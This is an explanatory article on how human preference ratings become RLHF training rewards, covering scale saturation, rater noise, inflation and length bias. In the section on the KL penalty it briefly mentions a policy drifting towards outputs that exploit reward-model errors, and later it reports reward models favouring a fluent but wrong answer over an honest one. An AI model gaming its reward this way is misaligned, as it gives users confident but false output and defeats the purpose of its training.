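# Saturation and weak discrimination in human preference ratings used as training rewards

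## How human ratings become a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it for qualities that no program can check, such as the tone of a reply, the pacing of a story, or whether advice suits the person who asked for it. People mark which outputs are better, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second predicts people will prefer. The method became widely known with ChatGPT in 2022 and is now one of several stages in training large language models. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that professional workforces still supply the judgments for the most popular models.

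Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to sleep better. One model replies in a single sentence, advising a regular bedtime, no caffeine late in the day, and a quiet, dark bedroom. Another gives steps for tonight, daily habits, a one-line rule, and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists. Lambert uses this pair to show how training changes a model's style, and both answers are good. A rater may have to give each answer a graded score, which is a mark on a fixed scale, or make a comparison, which is a judgment of which answer is better. On a simple five-point scale, 4 might stand for a correct, clear and useful answer and 5 for one that is also notably helpful. A rater could reasonably give both answers a 4, or prefer either one depending on how much they like lists.

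Other comparisons are easier to judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. A weak model names Jacob Zuma, a former president, and a stronger one names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. Almost any attentive rater will prefer the stronger model's answer. As models improve, more comparisons become as close as the one about sleep.

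### What raters record and what developers keep

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset whose raters both scored and compared answers. They first scored two answers to the same prompt on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness and other attributes. They then chose the better answer and marked it "slightly better", "better" or "much better". These grades record preference strength, which is how much better a rater finds the preferred answer. Raters could mark both answers as invalid but could not declare a tie, because the designers wanted them to commit to a choice and look harder at small differences. Three to five people judged most pairs. A successor dataset, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), kept the same options and used more than 6,400 raters for about 40,000 pairs.

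Much of this detail never reaches training. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) also collected preference strength in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early and influential Anthropic study. They dropped every comparison at the weakest strength and treated the rest as equally strong preferences. For the HelpSteer2 data, Wang and colleagues averaged the three closest judgments of each pair and discarded the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero. Discarding these pairs is sensible because a near-zero average usually means that the raters disagreed and the label is unreliable, but it leaves less data on close comparisons like the sleep question.

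### From judgments to scores

Developers next build a reward model, which learns from human judgments to give any output a numerical score. They usually start from a language model that already follows instructions and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that produces a single number.

With graded scores the training is direct: the reward model learns to predict the number the rater gave. Comparisons contain no numbers, so developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each output has a latent quality, an unobserved value that ratings report with some error, and it makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of outputs A and B, then:

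P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Under the formula, a rater is equally likely to pick either of two outputs with equal scores. The chance of picking the higher-scoring output is 56% at a gap of 0.25, 73% at a gap of 1, and 95% at a gap of 3. So even if the formula described raters perfectly, 44 in 100 would be expected to pick the lower-scoring output at a gap of 0.25.

Training adjusts the reward model to make people's choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. It is about 0.69 when the two outputs score equally, 0.05 when the chosen output scores 3 higher, and 3.05 when it scores 3 lower.

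The formula uses only the difference between two scores, which predicts how often people will choose one output over the other. Adding the same constant to every score therefore doesn't change the predictions, and a score of 4.2 has no meaning on its own. Bai and colleagues tested the predictions by sorting pairs by score difference and counting how often raters had chosen the higher-scoring output. The predictions matched the raters' choices very closely for reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons, and slightly less closely when the training data also included comparisons about harmful content.

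Real choices may not fit the formula. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that the training target is then the closest available approximation to the true choice probabilities, with more weight on the pairs that occur more often in the data. They also found that the number of comparisons a reward model needs depends on the margin between the outputs in a pair and on how well the comparisons link the outputs to one another. Learning from near-equal pairs takes more comparisons, which gives developers another reason to leave them out.

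### From scores to a new policy

The model in training is the policy, a name that treats it as a source of outputs: for any prompt it assigns probabilities to the possible replies. The policy produces replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The objective has two parts:

maximise: expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

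The first term is the average score of the policy's outputs. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have shifted, and β sets the penalty per unit of shift. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift towards outputs that exploit errors in the reward model rather than towards better outputs. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from the starting model to raise its score.

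A raw score does not tell the algorithm what to do with an output, since 4.2 may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. What counts is the advantage: how much better than average the output scored. Some algorithms train an additional network to estimate the average. Group-based methods, which became popular through the work of the Chinese company DeepSeek, obtain it by sampling several outputs to the same prompt and scoring them against each other:

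advantage = (reward of this output − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and outputs with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If four answers to the sleep question have rewards of 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards of 2, 3, 4 and 5 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the spread. The best answer would beat the worst in 57% of comparisons in the first group and 95% in the second, yet both groups affect the policy equally strongly. If the small differences in the first group are mostly error, the policy trains on that error as strongly as it would on real differences in quality. Lambert describes a variant that omits the division, so a smaller spread has a smaller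 effect on the policy. When all four rewards are identical, the extreme case of low reward variance, every advantage is zero under either version and the policy learns nothing from the reward on that prompt.

Training also makes the reward model's task harder. As the policy improves, more of its outputs are high-reward ones, close to the best it can produce, so the reward model has to rank good answers against other good answers. Human raters making new comparisons face the same problem, because developers prefer to collect comparisons on outputs from the current policy or a closely related one.

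### Where a real difference can disappear

Suppose the longer answer about sleep really is a little better. Whether the policy benefits from that difference depends on the discrimination of the scale, the rater and the reward model, meaning how reliably they give the better of two outputs the higher score.

If two answers both deserve at least a 5 on a scale that stops at 5, they receive the same rating even if one is better. A rating is saturated when further gains in quality change it little or not at all. A coarse scale can also hide differences lower down, when both answers fall within the same step. In the HelpSteer2 data, Wang and colleagues found that raters showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs whose helpfulness scores were equal. They take this as a sign that comparisons can separate answers more finely than five-point scores do. They are probably right, but the 45.5%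 overstates the evidence because raters sometimes agree by chance. If three raters each chose at random which answer was "slightly better", all three would agree a quarter of the time. Keeping only the three closest judgments out of as many as five makes chance agreement even more likely.

In other cases the rater does not perceive the difference, so a finer scale would not help. If the form has no tie option, the rater still has to give an answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, connect this to decades of survey research in which people gave opinions they did not hold, and gave different ones when asked again. One symptom is low agreement between judgments of the same item. On a statistic where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the raw HelpSteer2 comparisons reached 0.489. Removing outlying judgments and contested pairs raised this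 to 0.878 by taking out the hard cases, without making raters any better at perceiving differences. Developers also cannot count on such noise to average out. In harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

Finally, the reward model may fail to learn a difference that raters saw and recorded. When Bai and colleagues looked only at pairs in which both outputs scored above a threshold, the reward model's accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They give several reasons: telling sophisticated answers apart may take more ability, the training data contain few excellent answers, and two excellent answers tend to have similar scores. Similar scores would lower accuracy even for a perfect reward model. Where the true gap is 0.25, it would match an individual rater's choice only 56% of the time.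 Lower accuracy among good outputs is therefore weak evidence by itself that the reward model has missed something it could have learned.

### Discrimination and validity

A rating can distinguish finely between outputs and still lack validity, meaning that it measures the wrong thing. For example, a rater who always prefers the longer answer will be consistent, notice small differences and produce data that a reward model learns easily, but the policy trained on that reward will learn to write long answers.

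Bai and colleagues told their raters that lying is not helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the raters often preferred answers with web links that did not work. The reward models had a similar weakness. In one test, a user asks how a US presidential election works. One reply admits to not knowing and suggests a web search, while the other gives a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. The reward models scored the fluent reply far higher, though the researchers considered the honest one better. Anthropic staff had written the example by hand, and the reward models had trained only on machine-written text, which may account for part of the failure. Weak discrimination does not explain it, since the gap between the scores was large.

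Consistency checks will not reveal this kind of fault. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each can answer consistently and hold a genuine preference, but about a different quality from the one the developers had in mind. They think the usual assumptions of RLHF plausibly hold where one answer is clearly better, as with the South African president. Those assumptions are less safe for the sleep question, where one rater may want something to act on at midnight and choose the single sentence, while another wants a thorough plan and chooses the page of steps. Both see the difference between the answers, but an average of their votes would look like indifference. More raters or a longer scale would not resolve this. Clearer instructions might, if the two have only read "helpful" differently,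 but if they want different things from an assistant, a single score cannot satisfy both.

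## How rating scales run out of room at the top

### Quality, noise and thresholds

A rater scoring an answer on a five-point scale has to convert an impression of its quality into one of five numbers. A simple model treats the impression as the answer's latent quality plus random noise, which represents whatever varies from one rating to the next, such as the rater's attention or taste. The scale has four thresholds, and the score is one more than the number of thresholds the impression exceeds.

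Suppose the thresholds lie at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One unit of quality is then as large as the typical error in a single impression. An output of quality q clears a threshold t with probability Φ(q − t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the average score is:

mean score = 1 + Φ(q + 1.5) + Φ(q + 0.5) + Φ(q − 0.5) + Φ(q − 1.5)

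| Latent quality | Mean score | Gain over the row above | Share of ratings that are 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | | 7% |
| 1 | 3.93 | 0.93 | 31% |
| 2 | 4.62 | 0.69 | 69% |
| 3 | 4.93 | 0.31 | 93% |
| 4 | 4.99 | 0.07 | 99% |

Quality rises by the same amount in every row, but the last step adds less than a tenth as much to the mean score as the first. Almost every impression of a quality-3 output is already above the highest threshold, and the scale has no higher one for better outputs to reach. Statisticians call this bunching at the top of a scale a ceiling effect. It sets in gradually, with gains already shrinking while the mean is still well below 5.

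The effect on single judgments is larger than the averages suggest. If a rater scores one output of quality 3 and another of quality 4, the scores tie about 93% of the time, and the better output gets the higher score less than 7% of the time. For outputs of quality 0 and 1, the scores tie 22% of the time and the better output gets the higher score 63% of the time. The rater's impressions differ just as much in both cases, with the better output making the stronger impression 76% of the time, but the scores reflect less of that difference near the top of the scale. Averaging many ratings recovers some of the lost information, because scores near the top also vary less, but separating 3 from 4 with a given confidence takes about nine times as many ratings as separating 0 from 1.

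Stricter thresholds would solve the problem without any new categories. If raters moved the four thresholds up to 2, 3, 4 and 5, going from quality 3 to quality 4 would raise the mean score by 0.95. However, no thresholds would help if the outputs were all of nearly the same quality. In that case the task is saturated, meaning it is too easy to produce differences worth scoring, whereas a saturated scale fails to reflect differences that do exist. The scores can look identical in both cases, so telling them apart takes outside evidence, such as a second way of judging the same outputs or a harder set of tasks.

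### Top scores that come too easily

Speech synthesis researchers have long asked listeners to rate how natural a clip sounds, from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and reported the average as a mean opinion score. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that these scores have too little resolution and saturate as synthetic speech improves, which makes the best systems hard to tell apart.

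A listening test in *TTSDS2* (Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell, 2025) partly supports this. In the test, 200 listeners rated 20 systems on material ranging from clean audiobooks to children's conversations. The weakest system averaged 1.98. The top five averaged between 3.24 and 3.41, with margins of error of 0.13 to 0.15, so the scores separated strong systems from weak ones but could not rank the strong ones. The same listeners also compared synthetic clips with real recordings on a scale from −3 to 3. On that scale the top five ranged from −0.43 to 0.08, and the margins of error for the highest and lowest did not overlap, so at least one real difference did not show up in the opinion scores.

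But these scores were far below 5, and even real human speech averaged only 3.70. Some of the real recordings were noisy or came from children, which may have lowered their scores, and some listeners may avoid the top of a scale. Either way, the practical maximum for a system that imitates human speech was closer to 3.7 than to 5, so a developer who checked only for ratings piling up at 5 would have missed the problem.

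Translation is a clearer case of top scores being too easy to get. Each year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has people judge competing systems on new texts. Annotators usually mark each error in a passage as minor or major, then score the passage from 0 to 100. The scale's labels describe how much meaning a translation preserves: none at 0, most at 66, and 100 for a perfect translation. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) analyzed a sample of the 2024 English-to-Russian ratings, covering seven machine systems and a human translator. Seven of the eight averaged between 85.6 and 90.5, and statistical tests could not separate them.

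When better-qualified raters scored the same translations on the same scale, the averages for those seven fell to between 68 and 76. These raters marked about five times as many errors per passage. The original annotators had evidently given high scores to translations whose faults they had missed. In the threshold model's terms, their thresholds were low for translations of this quality, though the scale had room for lower scores.

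### References that act as a maximum

In some rating procedures, raters see an example of excellent work so that they all use the same standard. This makes sense while outputs fall short of the example. Once outputs match or exceed it, the example can keep their scores low.

Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues studied this in *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024), using a listening test designed for audio of intermediate quality. On each page, a listener hears a human recording labelled as the reference, then scores several unlabelled clips from 0 to 100. These include the synthetic versions, the same human recording again, and a deliberately degraded clip called the anchor. They collected 246,000 ratings of three speech systems in Hindi and Tamil from 492 listeners.

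In Tamil, the best system averaged 71.4 and the unlabelled human recording 85.2. Yet a separate group of 15 listeners who compared the two without knowing which was which slightly preferred the system, by 0.24 on a scale from −3 to 3. When the researchers repeated the scoring test with other listeners and without the labelled reference, the system's average rose to 76.6 and the human recording's fell to 78.7, which cut the gap from about 14 points to 2. Most listeners in the original test had apparently been scoring resemblance to the reference as well as quality, which favoured the human recording because it was identical to the reference.

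The Hindi results support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Removing the label cut the best system's deficit from 16.5 points to 7.6, mainly because the human recording scored lower. In the blind comparison, the system trailed the human recording by only 0.10. The label therefore explains only part of the Hindi gap.

Two further details support the explanation. The Hindi anchor, a muffled copy of the human recording that kept its rhythm and intonation, outscored all three systems. The test's rules require researchers to discard any listener who scores the unlabelled human recording below 90 on more than 15% of items. This is meant to remove careless listeners, but it also removes attentive ones who hear faults in the recording. When Varadhan and colleagues applied stricter versions of the rule to the Hindi data, the human recording's average rose and the systems' averages fell, while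 the ranking stayed the same. A quality check can therefore strengthen the ceiling effect by keeping listeners who treat the human recording as perfect.

When these ratings are used as a training reward, a policy that already matches the reference gains little reward by surpassing it, and may lose some for improvements that depart from it. If the reference is a human's work, this matters more as systems improve.

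### Tasks that have become too easy

Even a perfect rater with an unlimited scale will find few differences between two systems that both do a task well. Researchers can test for this by keeping the system the same and changing the material it is given.

In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026), who were developing a translation model at Cohere, had human annotators mark errors in one system's translations of the WMT24 texts and the newer WMT26 texts. Averaged over nine languages, 15.8% of the WMT24 passages and 24.0% of the WMT26 passages contained at least one major error. The rate rose from 22.9% to 37.1% for German and from 14.2% to 34.9% for Mexican Spanish. It hardly changed for Italian and fell from 29.9% to 19.3% for Korean.

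The researchers conclude that the older test is nearly solved for widely used languages. They acknowledge that the comparison is weakened by differences between the two rounds, which took place in different months, with somewhat different annotators, different competing systems and different labels on the scoring slider. They think the label changes had little effect on how annotators marked major errors. The rise in seven of nine languages is reasonable evidence that the WMT26 texts are harder, though the Korean result suggests that a change of annotators or texts can outweigh the general trend.

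The same problem affected the model's training. After an early stage of training, an automatic judge found no major errors in the model's translations of more than 90% of the training documents. The model would have learned little from documents chosen at random, so the developers kept only those on which an early version had made major errors or done worse than a human translator. This made the tasks harder without changing the scoring scale, which is the right fix when scores saturate because the tasks are too easy.

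The organisers of WMT had taken a similar step a year earlier. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts from the source text alone how well systems will translate it. The organisers used it to select the hardest news articles, social media threads and speech transcripts, and checked by hand that these were not merely garbled. They then chose for human scoring the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most.

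This left some room at the top of the scale for individual systems, but little for the field as a whole. For most passages, at least one system scored between 90 and 100, though the best single system often scored below 90. The human translations ranked in the top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs, which is another reason not to treat a human reference as the maximum. Developers building training data sometimes pick the best of many outputs for each prompt, and those picks will reach the crowded top of the scale sooner than the average output's score suggests.

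Literary texts received the highest scores, which surprised the organisers, who suggest two explanations. The literary texts had not been selected for difficulty, because too few stories were available. Annotators who look for errors may also give high scores to a translation that has none, even if it loses the author's voice. The first explanation is saturation of the task and the second is saturation of the scale, and they cannot be distinguished with these data. The second seems at least as likely, since few readers would consider fiction the easiest kind of text to translate well.

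How easy a task looks also depends on who checks the work. On the WMT24 English-to-Russian texts, the official annotators marked 0.22 major errors per passage, while the professional linguists whom Popov and colleagues recruited marked 1.74. This suggests that WMT24 looks "nearly solved" partly because annotators notice only so much in half a minute. The figures do not overturn the finding that WMT24 is easier than WMT26, because the linguists used a different severity scale and the Cohere comparison covered different language pairs. Developers should have careful raters check a task before discarding it as too easy.

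### Pressure to rate generously

Ratings can also rise because raters become less willing to give low ones. The best evidence comes from online marketplaces, where buyers rate sellers. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that average ratings had risen over time in all five marketplaces they examined. In the one they studied most closely, employers rate freelancers from 1 to 5 stars. The average rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect ratings rose from 33% to 85%.

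Better freelancers might explain this, so the researchers looked for measures of satisfaction that employers had less reason to inflate, including written reviews. They trained a model on early reviews to predict the star rating from the words, then applied it to later ones. Between 2006 and 2016, the actual average rating rose from 3.96 to 4.86, while the average predicted from the reviews rose only to 4.25. By this measure, inflation accounts for 67.7% of the increase, or more if employers also began to write more generously. Employers who called a freelancer's work "terrible" gave 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

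The marketplace had also begun asking employers for private feedback, which freelancers and other employers would not see. Of those who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% gave 4 stars or more in public. Almost no one gave favorable feedback in private and a low rating in public. Over nine months, private scores fell while public scores for the same jobs rose slightly.

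In March 2015, the marketplace announced it would publish averages of the private scores. It updated each average only after five new ratings, so that freelancers could not work out who had given which score. Private scores began to rise immediately, but the tone of the written reviews changed little. Fear of retaliation cannot easily explain the rise, because employers were still largely anonymous. Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers did not want to damage a freelancer's prospects.

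They describe the choice with a small model. An employer gains a benefit b from honesty, and a bad rating costs the freelancer an amount Δw in future pay. The employer feels some fraction c of that loss, and after poor work gives a good rating anyway if:

b ≤ c × Δw

The cost of a bad rating depends on what other employers do. Suppose half of all freelancers succeed at 80% of jobs and the rest at 20%, and pay matches expected results. If every employer is honest, a bad rating lowers pay by 0.36 of the value of a successful job. If nearly every dissatisfied employer gives a good rating, that figure falls to about 0.18, because a good rating is then weak evidence of the freelancer's ability. The pressure to inflate ratings therefore eases as inflation spreads, and ratings level off. With only two possible ratings, inflation stops there. On a five-star scale, it can continue, because once almost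 everyone receives 5 stars, employers can start to treat 4 as a bad rating and become reluctant to give it. In the threshold model, the thresholds move down while the form stays the same.

This pressure is probably weaker when people rate AI outputs. A paid rater who gives a chatbot's answer a 2 doesn't hurt anyone's livelihood, and Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation when people rate products. But if raters' standards change over time for any reason, a 4 from one year may represent work of different quality from a 4 in another, and a reward model trained on both will treat them as equal.

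### Adding more points to the scale

Expanding a crowded five-point scale to ten points, or a hundred, may do little to reduce crowding at the top. In the threshold model, if the new steps all lie below the old top threshold of 1.5, then 93% of ratings for a quality-3 output and 99% for a quality-4 output still land in the top category. The freelance marketplace is a real example of crowding on a finer scale. Its employers score six aspects of the work, and the weighted average can fall between whole stars. When the researchers sorted ratings from 2014 to 2016 into quarter-star steps, 82.8% were in the highest one.

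Finer steps can help away from the ceiling, but only if raters are consistent enough to use them. In the worked example, rounding an impression to the nearest whole step adds about 0.08 to a noise variance of 1. Even an infinitely fine scale would therefore reduce the number of ratings needed to estimate an output's quality by only about 8%. If the standard deviation of the raters' noise were half as large, the variance would be 0.25, and the same rounding would increase it by a third.

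The speech ratings that Varadhan and colleagues collected are far from that point. On a 0 to 100 scale, scores for a single system typically had a standard deviation of about 20. Some of this spread reflects real differences between clips, but listeners' average scores for the same system also varied widely. The researchers suspect that some listeners attended to rhythm and others to voice quality. Averages over many listeners were still stable, and one system that appeared twice under different names scored 68.99 and 68.47. In the Hindi test, it took at least 20 listeners to produce a ranking of systems that reliably resembled the full panel's. Few developers can afford 20 ratings of every output in a training set, so the scatter in individual scores matters more when they are used as rewards than when they are used to rank systems.

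Detailed guidelines reduced the scatter. A new group of 20 listeners in each language counted pronunciation mistakes, odd pauses and other faults and rated a few broader qualities, and a formula calculated the score from their answers. The standard deviation fell by 43% in Hindi and 53% in Tamil. In Tamil, the gap between the two systems that scored highest in the original test grew from about 0.3 to about 0.9 standard deviations. A fixed formula would make scores more uniform even if listeners perceived nothing new, so the drop in scatter is weak evidence by itself. The wider gap is stronger evidence because it means the scores lost more noise than signal.

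Translation gives the most direct test of whether a long scale is enough. Popov and colleagues compared three groups who judged the same Russian translations, all with scores that ran to 100:

| Raters | Median time per passage and system | Errors marked per passage | Groups of systems that tests could separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official WMT24 annotators | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 2 |
| In-house raters, same procedure | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 6 |
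| Professional linguists, new procedure | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 7 |

The first two rows matter most because the scale and procedure were essentially the same. The in-house raters had verified English skills and guidelines with extra examples of errors, and they took over four times as long. The linguists had more training and more time, but they also used five levels of error severity and scored accuracy and fluency separately, so no one can say how much each change contributed to their further gain.

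Separating more systems does not prove that the ranking is right. The in-house raters placed the human translation third, about three points behind the leading system, while the linguists placed it level with the leader. The results differed partly because fluency counted for half of the linguists' total score, and the human translation was the most fluent of the eight. The researchers had the in-house procedure repeated twice more, and averaging the three rounds changed the order of only two systems, which had been almost tied. The in-house raters were therefore at least measuring something repeatable, on a scale that had been too fine for the official annotators to use.

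## How well raters tell two good outputs apart

Comparisons have no top score, so a rater who would give two excellent answers 5 out of 5 can still say which one is better if the difference is large enough to notice.

### Thurstone's model of a comparison

The psychologist Louis Thurstone described this limit mathematically in 1927. His model starts like the threshold model of graded scores, with a noisy impression of each output's latent quality, but here the rater simply picks the output that made the stronger impression. If the noise in each impression is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the noise in the difference between two impressions has a standard deviation of σ√2. For two outputs whose qualities differ by d:

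P(choosing the better output) = Φ(d / (σ√2))

The rater chooses correctly 76% of the time when the quality gap is as large as the noise (d = σ), and 57% of the time when it is a quarter of that. Accuracy depends only on the gap, so outputs of quality 3 and 4, whose scores nearly always tied on the five-point scale, are as easy to compare as outputs of quality 0 and 1. Thurstone's curve is almost the same as the Bradley-Terry curve, and a gap of σ corresponds to a difference of about 1.15 in reward model scores.

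Comparisons also cancel some errors that affect graded scores. A rater in a harsh mood may score both outputs too low, but the same output still seems better. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, credit Thurstone with observing that people tell two things apart more reliably than they put an absolute value on one.

In this model, discrimination can fall for two reasons. The noise may grow, for example because the rater is tired, or the rater may perceive a smaller gap than the real one, for example because they don't check a false statistic in one answer. Asking more raters averages out the noise, but it can't reveal a difference that none of them noticed.

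### From agreement to accuracy

Developers rarely know which of two good outputs is really better, so they can't measure accuracy directly. They can, however, ask two people to judge the same pair. If each independently picks the better output with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

For the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected, Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, cites 63% agreement between the researchers and their raters. Solving the formula gives p of about 0.755, or a typical gap of just under one noise unit. The table shows how the quantities move together:

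| Gap, in noise units | One rater picks the better output | Two raters agree | Majority of five picks the better output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 57% | 51% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 54% | 75% |
| 1 | 76% | 64% | 91% |
| 2 | 92% | 86% | over 99% |

As two outputs get closer in quality, agreement between raters drops towards 50% faster than accuracy does. When the quality gap is a quarter of a noise unit, two raters agree only slightly more often than chance, but a larger panel could still recover some information from their judgments. Near-chance agreement in a small sample is therefore poor evidence that raters can't tell the outputs apart.

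The estimate of 0.755 assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If 26% of the pairs were obvious and raters guessed on the rest, they would still agree 63% of the time, but their accuracy would be only 63%. As long as raters do no worse than chance on any pair, the true figure lies between these two. The estimate also assumes that the researchers and the raters were equally accurate. If the researchers were right 85% of the time, the raters' accuracy would be about 69%. If both groups shared a bias, such as a preference for long answers, they would agree more often without being more accurate.

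*JudgmentBench* can be used to check how well raters tell good outputs apart, because its answers were deliberately written to differ in quality. An AI model answered 30 legal tasks at three levels, under instructions to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in depth, precision and four other respects. Fifty-one lawyers then made 1,530 comparisons. For each task they judged this way, they compared all three pairs of levels, so two thirds of the comparisons were between neighbouring levels and one third between the highest and lowest.

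The lawyers picked the higher level 66.9% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts 55.7% agreement, and actual agreement was 55.3%. The match is close partly because the lawyers usually saw different versions of the outputs, so quirks in a particular text rarely made them agree. The 66.9% rate doesn't measure how well lawyers tell outputs apart in general, because the researchers deliberately chose subtle differences after rejecting set-ups in which an AI judge picked the intended output up to 90% of the time.

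The formula works only when raters have to pick one of the two outputs. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) reports a study of AI-generated research ideas in which raters could also declare a tie. Two people gave the same verdict 44% of the time and preferred opposite outputs 10% of the time. In most of their disagreements, one person had a preference and the other declared a tie.

### Asking the same person twice

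Two raters may disagree because they want different things. Having one person judge the same pair twice mostly rules out that explanation. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test in which people compared chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the person, and the other did not. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

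The raters preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They repeated their preference in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called an answer "much better" (73.9%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better" (58.6%). Thurstone's model predicts less agreement when the gap is small, because noise can reverse it more easily, but with so few judgments the difference could easily be chance.

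The 58.6% is also a little better than it looks. Participants could answer "about the same", and a tie on the second occasion counted as a change, so random answers would have matched less than half the time. But the researchers had selected pairs whose answers differed substantially, and people still changed their minds about a third of the time. If that held more widely, much of the disagreement between raters would come from individual raters being inconsistent.

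A second small test had a similar result for a different kind of judgment. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were, then scored some pairs again with the order reversed. They gave the same overall similarity score both times in 16 of 24 cases. Inattention is unlikely to explain the other eight, since the raters gave the top score to 46 of 48 pairs of identical responses.

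Wu tested how firmly people hold their preferences by having 50 online raters choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice on a separate page. Four times per rater, Wu swapped the responses so that this page presented the rejected one as the rater's choice. Raters didn't detect the swap in 91% of the 200 trials. One rater had chosen a response about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate".

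Raters readily gave reasons for choices they hadn't made. This is weaker evidence about how well they discriminate than a repeat judgment, because the page no longer showed both responses and a rater may trust the page over their memory. People can see a difference between two texts and still forget, a minute later, which one they picked. The result is more troubling for developers who ask for written reasons as a check on quality.

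### Conflicts between scores and comparisons

In an older study, *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether scores and pairwise comparisons lead to the same preferences. Some people scored answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model of the time, on a scale of 1 to 7. Others compared the same answers in pairs and could declare a tie. The researchers then converted the scores into preferences, treating equal scores as a tie.

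The two methods gave different results for 59.4% of 500 pairs. In three quarters of these conflicts, one method produced a tie and the other a preference. The methods produced opposite preferences for 14.2% of all pairs. When both produced a preference, those preferences matched about two thirds of the time.

Scores and comparisons conflicted more often when the answers were close. The average difference in scores was 1.58 points where the two methods favored the same answer and 1.28 where they didn't. The raters who compared answers also disagreed with each other more on the conflicting pairs. Some of their explanations suggested that conflicts may also arise because people weigh qualities such as detail and accuracy differently when they score an answer than when they compare it with another.

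One group of 13 people did the scoring and a different group of 13 did the comparing, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from differences between people. It doesn't show that the same person would contradict themselves 59.4% of the time.

### Length and reading time

Long outputs take longer to judge, but their length is easy to see. In *JudgmentBench*, the higher-level output was the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes. In half of the pairs, the outputs differed in length by about 600 words or more, and reading those extra words alone would take more than two minutes at an ordinary speed. Lawyers saw each output in two comparisons, so they didn't always have to read both from scratch, but many probably skimmed.

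To find out how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 pairs again. They kept the excellent output in each pair but replaced the weaker one with a new, longer version. The share of choices favouring the excellent output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

If being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it, the excellent output would win 57.0% of comparisons at equal length, which is what Thurstone's model gives for a gap of a quarter of a noise unit. The excellent output's advantage over 50% could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1 to about 13 percentage points. The longer replacements may also have contained more useful analysis, in which case some lawyers were right to change their choice. Still, a good part of the lawyers' apparent ability to recognise better legal work depended on length.

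Giving raters more time might help, but the evidence is only observational. Lawyers picked the higher level in 70.8% of the comparisons that took at least the median time and 64.9% of the quicker ones. The researchers didn't assign the time at random, so the slower judgments may have come from more careful lawyers. The slower translation raters in Popov and colleagues' study found more errors, but they also had better qualifications and guidelines.

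Rating quickly is not a reliable sign of poor work. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators compared pairs of 450-word stories, with median times from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. One fast annotator, a professional reader, kept a steady pace throughout, and leaving out that person's judgments changed the overall result about as much as leaving out those of much slower annotators.

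### Missing expertise and unchecked facts

Raters without the right knowledge may not be able to tell a sound answer from one that only seems right. This is easiest to measure on tasks with correct answers. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who said they had expertise in English scored 68.5%, and those who didn't scored 69.0%. Students with relevant training scored 80.8%, even though English was their second language.

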